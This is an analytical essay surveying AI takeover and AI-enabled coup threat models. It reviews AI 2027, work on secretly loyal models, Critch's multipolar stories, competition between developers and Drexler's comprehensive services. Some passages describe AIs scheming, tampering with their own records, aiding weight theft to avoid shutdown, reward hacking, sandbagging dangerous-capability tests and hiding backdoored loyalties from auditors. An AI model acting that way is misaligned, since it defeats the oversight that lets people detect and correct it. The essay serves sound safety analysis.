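### What the scenario can support

A detailed account of how a takeover could happen helps us find points where someone could prevent it. It doesn't show that takeover is likely, and a story with many specific steps is less probable than any one of them. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their own account guesswork. They thought the progress they assigned to 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, and compared predicting the plans of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They consider it quite plausible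 that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent, and very plausible that nobody would catch it scheming. They prefer the slowdown to the race, but don't recommend all the choices that follow it.

The most important technical assumption may be that Agent-4's reasoning is unreadable. In April 2025, AI 2027 reported no known use of neuralese in any leading company's best models, but forecast that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. If the AIs that automate research still reason mostly in honest English, AI 2027 says, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

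The organisation behind the scenario has since changed some of the others. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explains that when the team published the original, it considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but 2027 was not its median forecast. The most likely year can come well before the date by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. The new version keeps the old dates to make comparison easier, and the team thinks events could unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035.

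They made bigger changes to the market. At the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind. The new Agent-4 also tries harder to survive. Expecting that OpenBrain may shut it down, it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, and its copies in China ally with DeepCent's AI. In America, the government has a rival company's model test Agent-4 for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

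A close race helps people here in a way it didn't in the original. They can use another model to investigate Agent-4 and to replace it, so they lose less by switching it off. But the order to switch it off applies only to the copies that OpenBrain runs, and by then Agent-4 has an ally abroad.

### Whether the argument assumes misalignment

A critic could accept that a misaligned workforce would be dangerous but ask why we should expect one. The shared weights explain how a fault would spread, but not why a model would seek power. Cotra describes a kind of training that could produce such a model, and Kokotajlo and colleagues depict one in their story.

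Amodei has criticised a common argument that this outcome is inevitable. The argument is that because developers train models on many different tasks, and gaining power is useful for most of them, a model learns to seek power in general and will eventually do so at people's expense. Amodei thinks this mistakes a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He also repeats his objection to assuming that models have one narrow goal, and doubts that a real model would pursue any goal with perfect consistency.

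Yudkowsky has replied that the number of goals makes no difference, and that theorists talked about an AI with one goal because it was simpler to explain. Someone who collects stamps, coins and clocks will want a bigger house just as a stamp collector will, and may want it more. More resources would likewise help a superintelligence with a hundred goals achieve nearly all of them.

The reply is convincing against the claim that an AI must be obsessed with one thing to be dangerous, but less so against Amodei's point about consistency. People with many goals also want more money, but most of them don't rob banks, because some of what they care about rules it out. A model that had picked up humanlike motives might have similar limits. Agent-4 has a messy set of drives, much as Amodei would expect, and becomes dangerous because concern for people isn't among them. That is possible, but AI 2027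 assumes it and acknowledges that it might be otherwise.

The argument requires only a substantial chance that the copies are misaligned and an inability to tell whether they are. Amodei accepts that the risk is real, and companies have little basis for ruling it out because they have trouble with testing. Pistillo and colleagues say there is a "significant chance" that a company will eventually hand its research to a misaligned agent, but they don't put a number on it, which makes it hard to know how much a developer should give up to avoid that outcome.

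A workforce could also fail without wanting power. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 has no plan against OpenBrain, but it produces work that looks good to its reviewers because training rewarded that. Its copies make some effort to align Agent-4 with the company's rules, but they can't reliably tell success from failure, and they aren't willing enough to give up performance for safety. Real models have shown a similar fault. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a case at OpenAI in which models in training hacked the grading system to get higher scores, and researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. Thousands of copies with that habit could ruin a company's safety research while its reports kept looking better. The critic's objection is much stronger against the inference from a workforce that cuts corners to one that shares a hidden plan.

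## The view that the danger lies with the people who command the copies

A workforce of copies with no hidden plan of its own can be dangerous if the person in charge of it has one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. In their account, the copies can be perfectly aligned with whoever gives the orders, and their obedience makes them dangerous.

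### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell a journalist. Suppose a mayor wants the ballots from one district to disappear. He needs a clerk to misfile them, a driver to take them away and a police officer to ignore the complaints, and one honest person could ruin the plan. If obedient copies of one model do all these jobs, the mayor doesn't need other people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has limited power throughout history, and that AI labour could remove this limit.

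Military coups show how the limit works and how it can fail. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that it already has. Nobody wants to be on the losing side, so the plotters capture a radio station and announce their victory, which starts to look true if nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest does nothing. Very few of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 happened in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, whereas robot soldiers would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them.

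### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier: AI that openly answers to one leader, AI that secretly does so, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

"Singular loyalty" means open obedience to one person. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, since nobody has ever expected a drone to check whether an order is legal. A president with an army of such robots wouldn't need brilliant strategic advice from AI, because the strategy would be obvious. In a war, the military might also rush the robots into service before anyone had agreed on limits.

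Some models already favour the boss they report to without being told to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models to advise an imaginary company whose chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In each trial, the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and recommended how much to cut from research or marketing. Models reporting to the chief executive recommended larger cuts when income was about to fall $30,000 short of the target than when it was about to clear it, by 8.1% of the budget. The increase was 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor and 3.5% for those reporting to the board.

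The gap between chief executive and auditor just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Three of the eight models showed no clear effect, and all eight are older than the models that now do research inside AI companies. A slightly deeper budget cut is also far less serious than a coup. But the models had explicit instructions to be objective, so a reader could easily mistake their advice for a neutral opinion.

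A leader who can't openly demand obedience from AI models might secretly build it into them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. A narrowly loyal model might insert a particular security flaw whenever it sees a certain password. A broadly loyal one looks for ways to help that actor in every task and decides for itself how to do so. A coup would probably require something close to broad loyalty, since nobody could list every useful action in advance.

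So far, the evidence mostly concerns narrow versions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular actor under specific conditions. With a realistic amount of access, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. It is not yet known whether anyone can build the broad version with current methods.

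One commercial model has behaved a little like this, apparently by accident. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

The 2026 blog post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that a catastrophe would require three conditions at once: an attacker can train a secret loyalty into a model, the loyalty stays hidden, and the model has the ability and opportunity to do great harm. The post forecasts that all three will probably hold within a few years. It also argues that an attacker would most likely have an automated AI researcher do the work, so a company's internal AI workforce would be the natural tool.

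Powerful AI is most useful to a plotter if nobody else has anything like it. Davidson and colleagues expect fewer companies to be able to afford the best models, and they think automated research could put one company well ahead of the others, though how long that lead would last is disputed. Access may also narrow within the leading company, which might restrict its most dangerous models to a few employees while its chief executive demands an unmonitored version without safeguards, supposedly to get more work done.

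They also estimate how large a workforce one person might command. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies.

### A chief executive's route to power

A company's leadership could start down this route through ordinary business decisions, without any sinister motive, by replacing researchers with copies because the copies are cheaper and faster. As the staff shrinks, the decisions that people still make fall to a small group at the top, which Pistillo and colleagues describe as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. Human control of these decisions is less reassuring when the main worry is the chief executive than when it is misaligned copies, because many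 of the people who might have objected no longer work at the company.

The company then keeps its best model to itself, perhaps for a good reason, such as keeping it from criminals. The chief executive now has better advice on strategy, law and hacking than any regulator, and few outsiders know how much better. Copies of the model can develop weapons in private, with no human engineers to report it. They can also make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive and teach it to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Each loyal model builds the next, until one designs systems that a government buys.

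The chief executive could then seek power through the state. In one of Davidson and colleagues' fictional scenarios, Nathan Reeves runs a government AI project and replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself, and the army deploys them without knowing this. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. A company that supplied the army could do the same. Reeves doesn't set out to rule the country, and Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would start with modest ambitions.

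In another scenario, a company automates its research and then the rest of its work, earns trillions of dollars, and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which overpower key officials and patrol the capital.

Amodei has suggested a way to seize power without robots. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that AI companies could "brainwash their massive consumer user base", since some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He wants much closer scrutiny of how AI companies are run. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". If power concentrates by accident, someone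 could gain the means to seize it before they had thought of doing so.

### What a coup shares with AI takeover

A secretly loyal workforce and a misaligned one could behave in much the same way. Both have a hidden purpose, pass it on to the next model, and deceive the people who test them. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* anticipates the reaction that researchers have already worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists human insiders and misaligned AI as separate threats, though both can directly reach a company's training data and the systems that train its models. The AI risks retraining or shutdown rather than prison, so criminal law can't deter it the way it can deter a human insider.

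Many defences work against both misaligned AI and people who misuse their command of it. Auditors can search for a hidden goal without knowing who put it there, and good records of training data and computing use help in either case. Davidson told AXRP that the emphasis differs, however. People who fear misalignment look for agents running without permission, while a chief executive's agents would have permission. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty can also test whether a model treats one executive differently from comparable people, but they have no such list of suspects for an aim that emerged by accident.

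### Obedience and refusal

The remedies conflict when a model receives an order it thinks is wrong. Someone who fears misaligned copies wants a model that lets people correct it or shut it down even when it disagrees, while someone who fears the chief executive wants one that can refuse. If an executive told the copies to change how they train the next model and to keep the change out of the records, refusing might stop a coup. But a misaligned model trying to protect its successor could refuse an honest correction in the same words and accuse the executive of plotting. An outsider would have trouble telling the two refusals apart.

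Davidson and colleagues want companies to train models to obey the law, to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. They also want autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that the orders are legal. They admit that people may not trust AI with such judgments, and that a leader might use AI to find arguments that persuade the systems to join a coup.

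One compromise is a model that declines to help with a suspicious order but never resists correction or shutdown. This could work fairly well inside an AI company, because building a secret loyalty into a model takes skilled work and the executive would have to find someone else to do it. The executive must not have access to a version of the model without safeguards, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies avoid making one. The compromise works less well in an army, where a plotter may still win if a tenth of the robots obey and the rest decline to take part.

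Requiring AIs to obey the law could make a country too hard to change. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that the United States began as an illegal breakaway from Britain, and Davidson conceded that even a carefully designed rule might have this effect. An automated army would have to respond somehow if, say, California tried to secede, and its designers might determine that response without realising it.

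The two dangers also support different answers on whether a country should combine its AI companies into one project. A single project could reduce racing and better protect its models from theft, which might leave more time to deal with misalignment. But its leaders would have no equally capable rival to check their work, so Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralisation unless other risks made it necessary.

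### Who could stop a company

A board can dismiss a chief executive, employees can walk out, the owner of a rented datacenter can cut off the chips, and the state can send in the police. Davidson agrees that a coup would fail if the company told its staff about it, because people would talk. But automation could replace the employees who would need to know. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he returned within a week after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Their threat worked because the company needed them. A company run by copies could ignore its few remaining employees, whether they wanted the chief executive to stay or go.

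Boards, cloud providers and governments can act only if they know what AI companies are doing. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to tell auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties what their models can do and how they use their computing power, whether or not the law requires it. They also want separate teams to control different stages of training, and security that even the most senior executives can't bypass. A determined leader might remove some of these protections, but Davidson and colleagues expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if they already had an easy way to seize power.

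Another objection is that a lead in AI research does not give a company an army. Davidson and colleagues reply that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, and that a company far ahead in hacking might seize robots that the army already uses. Their drone scenario is less convincing, because a government would notice trillions of dollars' worth of factories and robots long before the drones appeared. They could answer that the factories would be legal and look harmless until someone converted them. For that reason, they want governments to supervise factories based on what the factories could make.

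Davidson told AXRP that a company would face a more serious difficulty: a real army would use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, and the company would need hidden control over enough of them. Military contractors might find flaws in the designs, and the army would already be looking for foreign sabotage. Even a successful deception could be discovered years later if someone had kept the model's weights and invented a better test. A president who openly demands loyal robots avoids most of these problems, so a coup looks considerably easier for a president than for a company.

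When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover, but called the number "very made up". He got there by imagining two doubtful steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher because either a president or a company might try. His estimate shows how seriously he takes the risk, but it is weak evidence of how likely a coup is.

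People who use AI to seize power might also lose it to the AI. Filan argued that a model able to hide its loyalty to a chief executive could also hide its disloyalty, and that even a 5% chance of this should worry an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could teach a model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping a better test to itself. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before models can scheme on their own, because a whole workforce of AI researchers could work out the deception for them. But he conceded that a plotter worried about misalignment might hesitate to spread the model as widely as a coup would require.

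A plotter who wasn't worried that the copies might be misaligned would be more dangerous. He would have to give them a great deal of power and exclude most of the people who could check on them, since those people would oppose the coup. If the copies were secretly misaligned, Davidson and colleagues think the coup might well succeed for a time, until the copies seized power for themselves.

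## The view that competition between developers keeps power divided

A chief executive who commands every AI copy in a company, or a misaligned model that has taken over its research, still has to deal with the people, companies and governments outside it. Some writers think this is the best reason to doubt that one laboratory's AI workforce could take over the world. They expect several such workforces, or "countries of geniuses", to watch and resist one another, much as European states repeatedly allied against whichever one seemed about to dominate the continent.

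### Progress in small steps

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky would say more than 10%. They had in mind a program written by hand, unlike a language model, but Hanson's reasons came from the study of economic growth and apply more widely.

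In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that living things and industries improve through many small changes, and that we should expect the same of intelligence. He thinks even language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain. To illustrate how this would limit a developer's lead, suppose that a hundred separate tricks each make a model 2% more efficient, for a combined gain of about seven times. A developer that knows all of them is only about 10% ahead of a competitor that knows ninety-five. If the whole gain came from one discovery, the developer that made it would be seven times as efficient as its competitors until one of them worked it out.

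Firms also trade with and copy each other, which is easier now that the leading developers use similar methods. One developer still can't transfer a skill directly from another's weights into its own model, but it can learn the method used to produce that skill.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes Hanson's later forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may one day double every few months. At one doubling every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. But he expects many firms to share in the growth, because he thinks single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. He told AI Impacts that he might change his mind about intelligence if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system.

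Even without a single large innovation, a company whose AI agents make thousands of small discoveries in private could pull far ahead if they make new ones faster than the old ones leak out. Hanson's evidence comes from industries where human researchers could take what they knew to their next job.

### From capability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. They say a new technology goes through invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product that people build from it. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people and organisations adapt to what it can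 do.

Most of the delay comes after the invention. Even if a developer trained a model that scored highly on tests and read medical scans better than any radiologist, each hospital would still have to connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for mistakes, and retrain its staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI system could be extremely capable and still have little power if people don't give it any. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that control will remain mainly with people and organisations, and that directing AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

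This is a good reply to anyone who treats intelligence as equivalent to military power. It is a weaker reply to the worry about internal workforces, because an AI developer doesn't have to wait for outside organisations such as hospitals to adopt its models. It can use a new model in its own research the same day, and the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes shows how quickly a developer can adopt its own product. Slow diffusion would delay the company more at the next stage, when it needs factories, robots or political support. Even if people and organisations stay in control, that control could still belong to a single chief executive and his company, which is what Davidson and colleagues worry about.

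*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, though it isn't a reason to expect a sudden change. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, which means helping society adapt to harms it can't predict, including potentially catastrophic ones.

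### A patchwork of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) could emerge as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general on its own. AGI here means AI that can do any task people routinely do. For example, to write a financial report, one agent might divide up the job while others find the company's filings, extract the figures and run the analysis.

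Tomašev and colleagues make a mainly economic argument. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, and specialised agents find customers. If agents can easily exchange messages, they can also hire one another. Tomašev and colleagues think people might govern such a system more easily than a single superintelligence, because they could regulate dealings between agents without reading the thoughts inside one mind. They propose that every agent have a registered owner and put down a deposit before risky work, losing the deposit if it misbehaves. They would also halt the market automatically when activity spikes and limit how much computing power any group of agents can gather.

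The patchwork picture fits the wider market better than it fits a single laboratory. OpenAI lets some researchers' agents use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing a day, so it evidently doesn't insist on the cheapest adequate worker. A laboratory could also build its own patchwork of specialised agents that all run on the same weights and take orders from the same managers. That patchwork wouldn't divide power, because all its pieces would have the same owner. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model may be less at odds with each other than a mixed group would be. They also warn that one collective of agents could outcompete the rest of the market and resist correction.

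### How rivals stay close, and how they could resist

Knowledge leaks out of companies when engineers change jobs and when some researchers publish their results. A competitor can also ask a released model many questions and train its own model on the answers, gaining some of the released model's skill without having to discover how to produce it. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model but still needs enough chips to run it.

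An internal workforce would close several of these leaks. Copies of a model don't resign and join a competitor, and a company that replaces half its researchers with copies has half as many people who might. Outsiders can't query a model the company hasn't released, and the company will publish less if it fears its competitors. Theft becomes more tempting as the model improves, but it would be an odd thing to rely on for safety, and the thief would also get any flaw or secret loyalty in the weights.

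Developers also depend on a small number of chip suppliers. A supplier has a commercial reason to keep several customers in business, since a single customer could dictate prices. The supplier could refuse to sell to a company that looked dangerous. However, the chips already in that company's datacenters would keep working, so a refusal would limit the company's growth but wouldn't shut down its AI workforce.

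Rival AI could help with defence. If one company's agents were looking for ways into the banking system, another company's agents could look for the same weaknesses and help the banks fix them. Rival agents could also inspect a suspect model, as they do in the AI Futures Project's revised scenario. States can resist most directly, since they can regulate a company, seize its datacenters or send soldiers. A company that tried to take over one country would also alarm all the others.

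Even with many developers, these defences work only if someone notices what the dangerous workforce is doing, is capable enough to oppose it, and wants to. Competitors can do little against another developer if they don't know what it has built.

### When the rivals have the same flaw

Similar training could make rivals fail together, as Amodei fears, which would make them much less useful as a check. If their failures were independent and each of five developers had a one-in-ten chance of misalignment, the chance that all five were misaligned would be 1 in 100,000, so there would almost always be an aligned workforce to oppose a misaligned one.

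Now suppose that there is a 5% chance of a flaw in the methods all five use, which would make every workforce misaligned, while each developer's total risk stays at 10%. The chance of at least one misaligned workforce falls from 41% to about 28%, because failures now tend to occur together. But the chance that all five are misaligned, leaving no sound workforce, rises to 5%, which is 5,000 times higher than before. Judging safety only by how often something goes wrong would make the world seem safer despite this increase.

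The problem would also be harder to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes how a group of similar agents can all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence. To the people in charge, this looks like several independent checks that all passed. If a government asked one company's model to examine another's, and both had learned the same bad habit, a clean report would mean very little. Tomašev and colleagues state that the layers of defence in their own plan are robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

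Models that share a flaw are not necessarily allies. If two models each want power for themselves, they share a flaw that gives them a strong reason to fight each other. A commenter on *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, a forum page about an essay by Hanson, thinks rival AI factions may never form, since AIs might have similar values or be better than people at coordinating. Similar values would unite AIs only if those values favoured the same outcome, and nobody has shown that this would be true of separately trained models.

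### Bargains and mergers

Rivals with different aims may still prefer a deal to a war, and the deal may leave humans out. The misaligned AIs in *AI 2027* make such a deal. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described another in a story in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Three automated organisations cover the Earth's surface with factories that build more factories. One grows faster than the others, but to avoid conflict they divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Humans eventually die out even though power remains divided, because the factories use up what people need to live.

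Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, is more hopeful about such bargains. If AIs could own property, they would have something to lose if the legal system collapsed. Each would also hesitate to support robbing anyone else, for fear of being next. This might well restrain AIs that depend on the same courts as people. But it works only if robbing people would make AIs feel less safe. It might not, because AIs could agree on a rule that protects only AIs. Similarly, colonial powers often respected each other's claims while taking land from the people who lived there.

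Companies can also stop being rivals. If two of five developers merged, they would have little reason to keep running the weaker model, so five sets of weights might become four while the number of copies stayed the same. Nationalisation could go further and put all of a country's leading models under one command, leaving no domestic rival to check them.

### What a race does to caution

Competition also gives each developer a reason to automate its research sooner, since a company that keeps waiting for human approval may fall behind. This makes it more likely that someone will build an unsafe AI workforce, even if rivals would make that workforce less dangerous.

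*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia described in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), models this problem mathematically. In the model, two firms develop a technology, and the further they take it, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm wants the other to stop first. The firm that stops first bets that its rival is rational and will stop in response. If the rival never stops, the first firm has given up the race without removing the danger.

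The result depends on trust. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone. When trust is low, disaster is certain in every equilibrium because the risk never goes away. With a constant risk of 2% a month, the firms would have about a 30% chance of getting through five years, and that chance would keep falling towards zero for as long as they raced. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

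Better information about a rival doesn't always help. When each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each has more to gain by stopping first, because its rival can respond sooner, but also more reason to wait and see. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop early, though that equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough. This complicates the hope that several countries of geniuses would be safe because they watched each other. But the model assumes that both firms know how the risk grows with the technology. Real developers disagree about whether there is much risk, and a chief executive who thought the danger was negligible would keep going however much he trusted his competitors.

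### Catastrophe without a single culprit

Critch also explores the worry behind the fast-moving factory story in slower stories. In one, companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it direct the staff, and companies that don't fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what Critch calls a "production web". They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people understand that the companies are using up farmland, water and oxygen, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

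In Critch's second version of the story, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose business to countries without them. All the versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more, faster, remains. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, when a group of friends is walking to a restaurant, it doesn't matter much who is in front, and someone who wanders off usually catches up. To keep one of them away from the restaurant, it might be easier to change the whole group's plan than to divert that person.

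Shutting down or aligning one company's AI might not be enough to stop such a process, since another company could take its place. Critch recommends giving the AIs strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure on them by developing better ways for companies and countries to cooperate.

The stories may tacitly rely on ordinary misalignment. An AI that really served its shareholders would surely warn the board long before the oxygen ran out, since the shareholders would die without it. The stories are more convincing if the boards give up control themselves. A board might notice that its meetings slow the company down and tell the AI to consult it less often, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same. The AI would be obeying instructions but would know less and less about what the board wanted. In the slow version, though, people would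 have years to object, and an AI that still cared about its shareholders could propose a truce. Extinction would require either badly misaligned AIs or an extraordinary failure to reach an agreement that almost everyone wanted.

A catastrophe caused by war requires fewer assumptions. Critch imagines two countries whose AI systems watch for an attack and retaliate automatically with full force. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Leaving the final decision to people doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information. A commenter on *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a forum discussion of a 2023 essay by Hanson, describes a similar exchange of cyberattacks between two states' AI agents. Both scenarios require at least two armed powers that distrust each other, but neither requires a misaligned workforce or an AI that seeks to rule.

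### A few unified actors in competition

An intermediate view is that the world contains a handful of powerful AI workforces, each internally unified and competing with the others, rather than one dominant AI or a market of many independent ones. On this view, if five developers each run ten million copies, we should count five actors rather than fifty million.

An important conclusion of the unipolar argument still holds when several developers compete, because one flaw or secret loyalty can still corrupt a whole developer. Competition can keep any one company from dominating the others, but it does little to prevent that corruption or to divide power inside each company.

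If competition keeps power divided, there is more than one actor to fear. One developer's corrupted AI workforce would still face the others, so its corruption would not necessarily decide everyone's future, and it might have to hide, bargain or fight. But a government that made the leading developer perfectly safe could still face a disaster from the developer in third place, or from a war or a deal between several of them. It would need to inspect all the workforces, and it would want them to differ enough that they were unlikely to fail together.

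A world of competing developers looks like great-power politics with perfectly obedient armies, and has little to do with I.J. Good's idea of one machine that outthinks everyone. But perfect obedience is a strong assumption. If copies of one model report each other's misconduct, compete for credit or just work on separate tasks, their developer is more like an ordinary company with unusually similar staff than a country under one ruler.

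## Do copies of one model act as one agent?

If copies of a model act as one agent, most of a company's research could serve a single hidden aim. But if they act as thousands of similar, separate agents, anyone with a hidden plan has to get it past copies that may not share it.

### Four meanings of "one agent"

People who call a population of copies one agent may mean any of four things:

- **The same dispositions:** two copies respond alike to the same situation.
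- **The same goal:** the copies want the same outcome in the world.
- **Coordination:** they can find each other, divide up work and keep to a plan.
- **Loyalty:** a copy will accept a loss to help another copy.

Shared weights guarantee that copies of a model have the same dispositions, but not that they pursue the same outcome. When a chess program plays itself, the same weights choose the moves for both sides, but each side's moves are chosen to beat the other. Copies of a language model could be opponents in the same way. If the buyer and the seller of a house each ask a copy to negotiate the price, any money one copy gains for its client comes from the other client. But a goal such as "this house goes to a family with children" doesn't depend on who is pursuing it, so both copies could work towards it, and either could leave the job to the other.

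A goal such as "my task succeeds" doesn't always set copies against each other, though. Students who sit different exams aren't competing, and if one machine marks all their papers, they would all gain from learning how to fool it. They might cooperate closely until they had passed, without caring about each other's results.

Being alike helps copies coordinate on some tasks and hinders them on others. Two copies that had to meet in Paris without speaking would probably choose the same landmark. If each had to search half of a library and they hadn't agreed who would take which half, they would probably search the same half. To divide up work, they need a way to communicate or someone to assign tasks.

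Copies with the same dispositions can still behave very differently, because they rarely face the same situation. One may have instructions to write code and another to find faults in it. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems outside its task could be more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and software that customers get than in the sparser set-up used for testing. A company may also give some copies further training, which makes their weights slightly different.

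Loyalty needs an explanation of its own. In Shulman's superorganisms it came from competition, and nothing about shared weights produces it automatically.

### Three hundred agents or thirty thousand

If each of the 30,000 agents that Anthropic reported had a 1% chance of being disposed to betray the company, the expected number of disloyal agents would be 300, but the danger could still vary greatly.

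If each agent's chance of being disloyal is independent of the others', about 300 agents will be disloyal, and the number will nearly always be between 265 and 335. They work among about 29,700 others who may expose them, and they can't easily tell whom to trust. If a plot needed ten agents picked at random, the chance that all ten were disloyal would be 1 in 100 billion billion.

Now suppose that, because the agents share weights, either all of them are loyal or all of them are disloyal, with a 1% chance that all 30,000 are disloyal. The expected number of disloyal agents is still 300, but in the bad case no loyal agent would be left to expose the plot. Similarly, an insurer can plan for 300 house fires a year in a town of 30,000 houses, but a fire that burned down the whole town could ruin it, even if the chance of such a fire was only 1%.

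Loyalty is easier to check if it depends on the weights that all copies share, provided the company has a reliable test. Testing one copy would then settle the question for all of them, whereas agents with independent loyalties would each have to be tested. But a test that misses the problem in one copy will probably miss it in the others too, so repeating it 30,000 times won't help much.

Real models are probably somewhere in between, with tendencies that appear only in certain circumstances. Suppose the weights have a 5% chance of containing a tendency toward disloyalty, and a fifth of the agents meet circumstances that trigger it. The company then has a 95% chance of no disloyal agents and a 5% chance of about 6,000, which again averages 300. A copy could pass an honest, careful test because the tester never created those circumstances. The same arithmetic applies across companies if their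 training methods share a flaw.

### Drexler's case for research without a common aim

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could automate research without becoming one agent in any of these senses, except perhaps coordination. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he divided AI research into tasks such as gathering data, proposing designs, training models, testing them and comparing the results. A separate AI system could do each task with limited time and computing, then hand over its work.

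As AI systems improved, they would speed up research, and some of that research would produce better systems. In Drexler's account, this self-improvement loop runs through the whole research process instead of one mind, and no single system has to redesign itself or have goals for what happens after it delivers a result.

Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that could do any task people wanted, including developing new services when the existing ones weren't enough. The collection would be general even though no single system in it was, just as a city's residents can together build a hospital, cook a banquet and repair a violin even though no one resident can do all three.

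He also thought that customers would have little reason to want anything else. Someone who needs a bridge needs designs, cost estimates and safety checks. A system can produce a good design without wanting the bridge to exist, and giving it that wish wouldn't improve the design. People could choose among proposals from several systems, even for very large projects.

Such services could also check each other. One system might design the bridge while others, with different training and information, looked for faults. To collude, the systems would have to recognise each other, communicate unnoticed, and trust each other to give up the reward for reporting a fault. Drexler thought designers could make this difficult. He accepted that someone might still build a powerful agent with broad aims of its own, but he argued that automating research didn't require such an agent, and that people with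 comprehensive services would be better prepared to deal with one.

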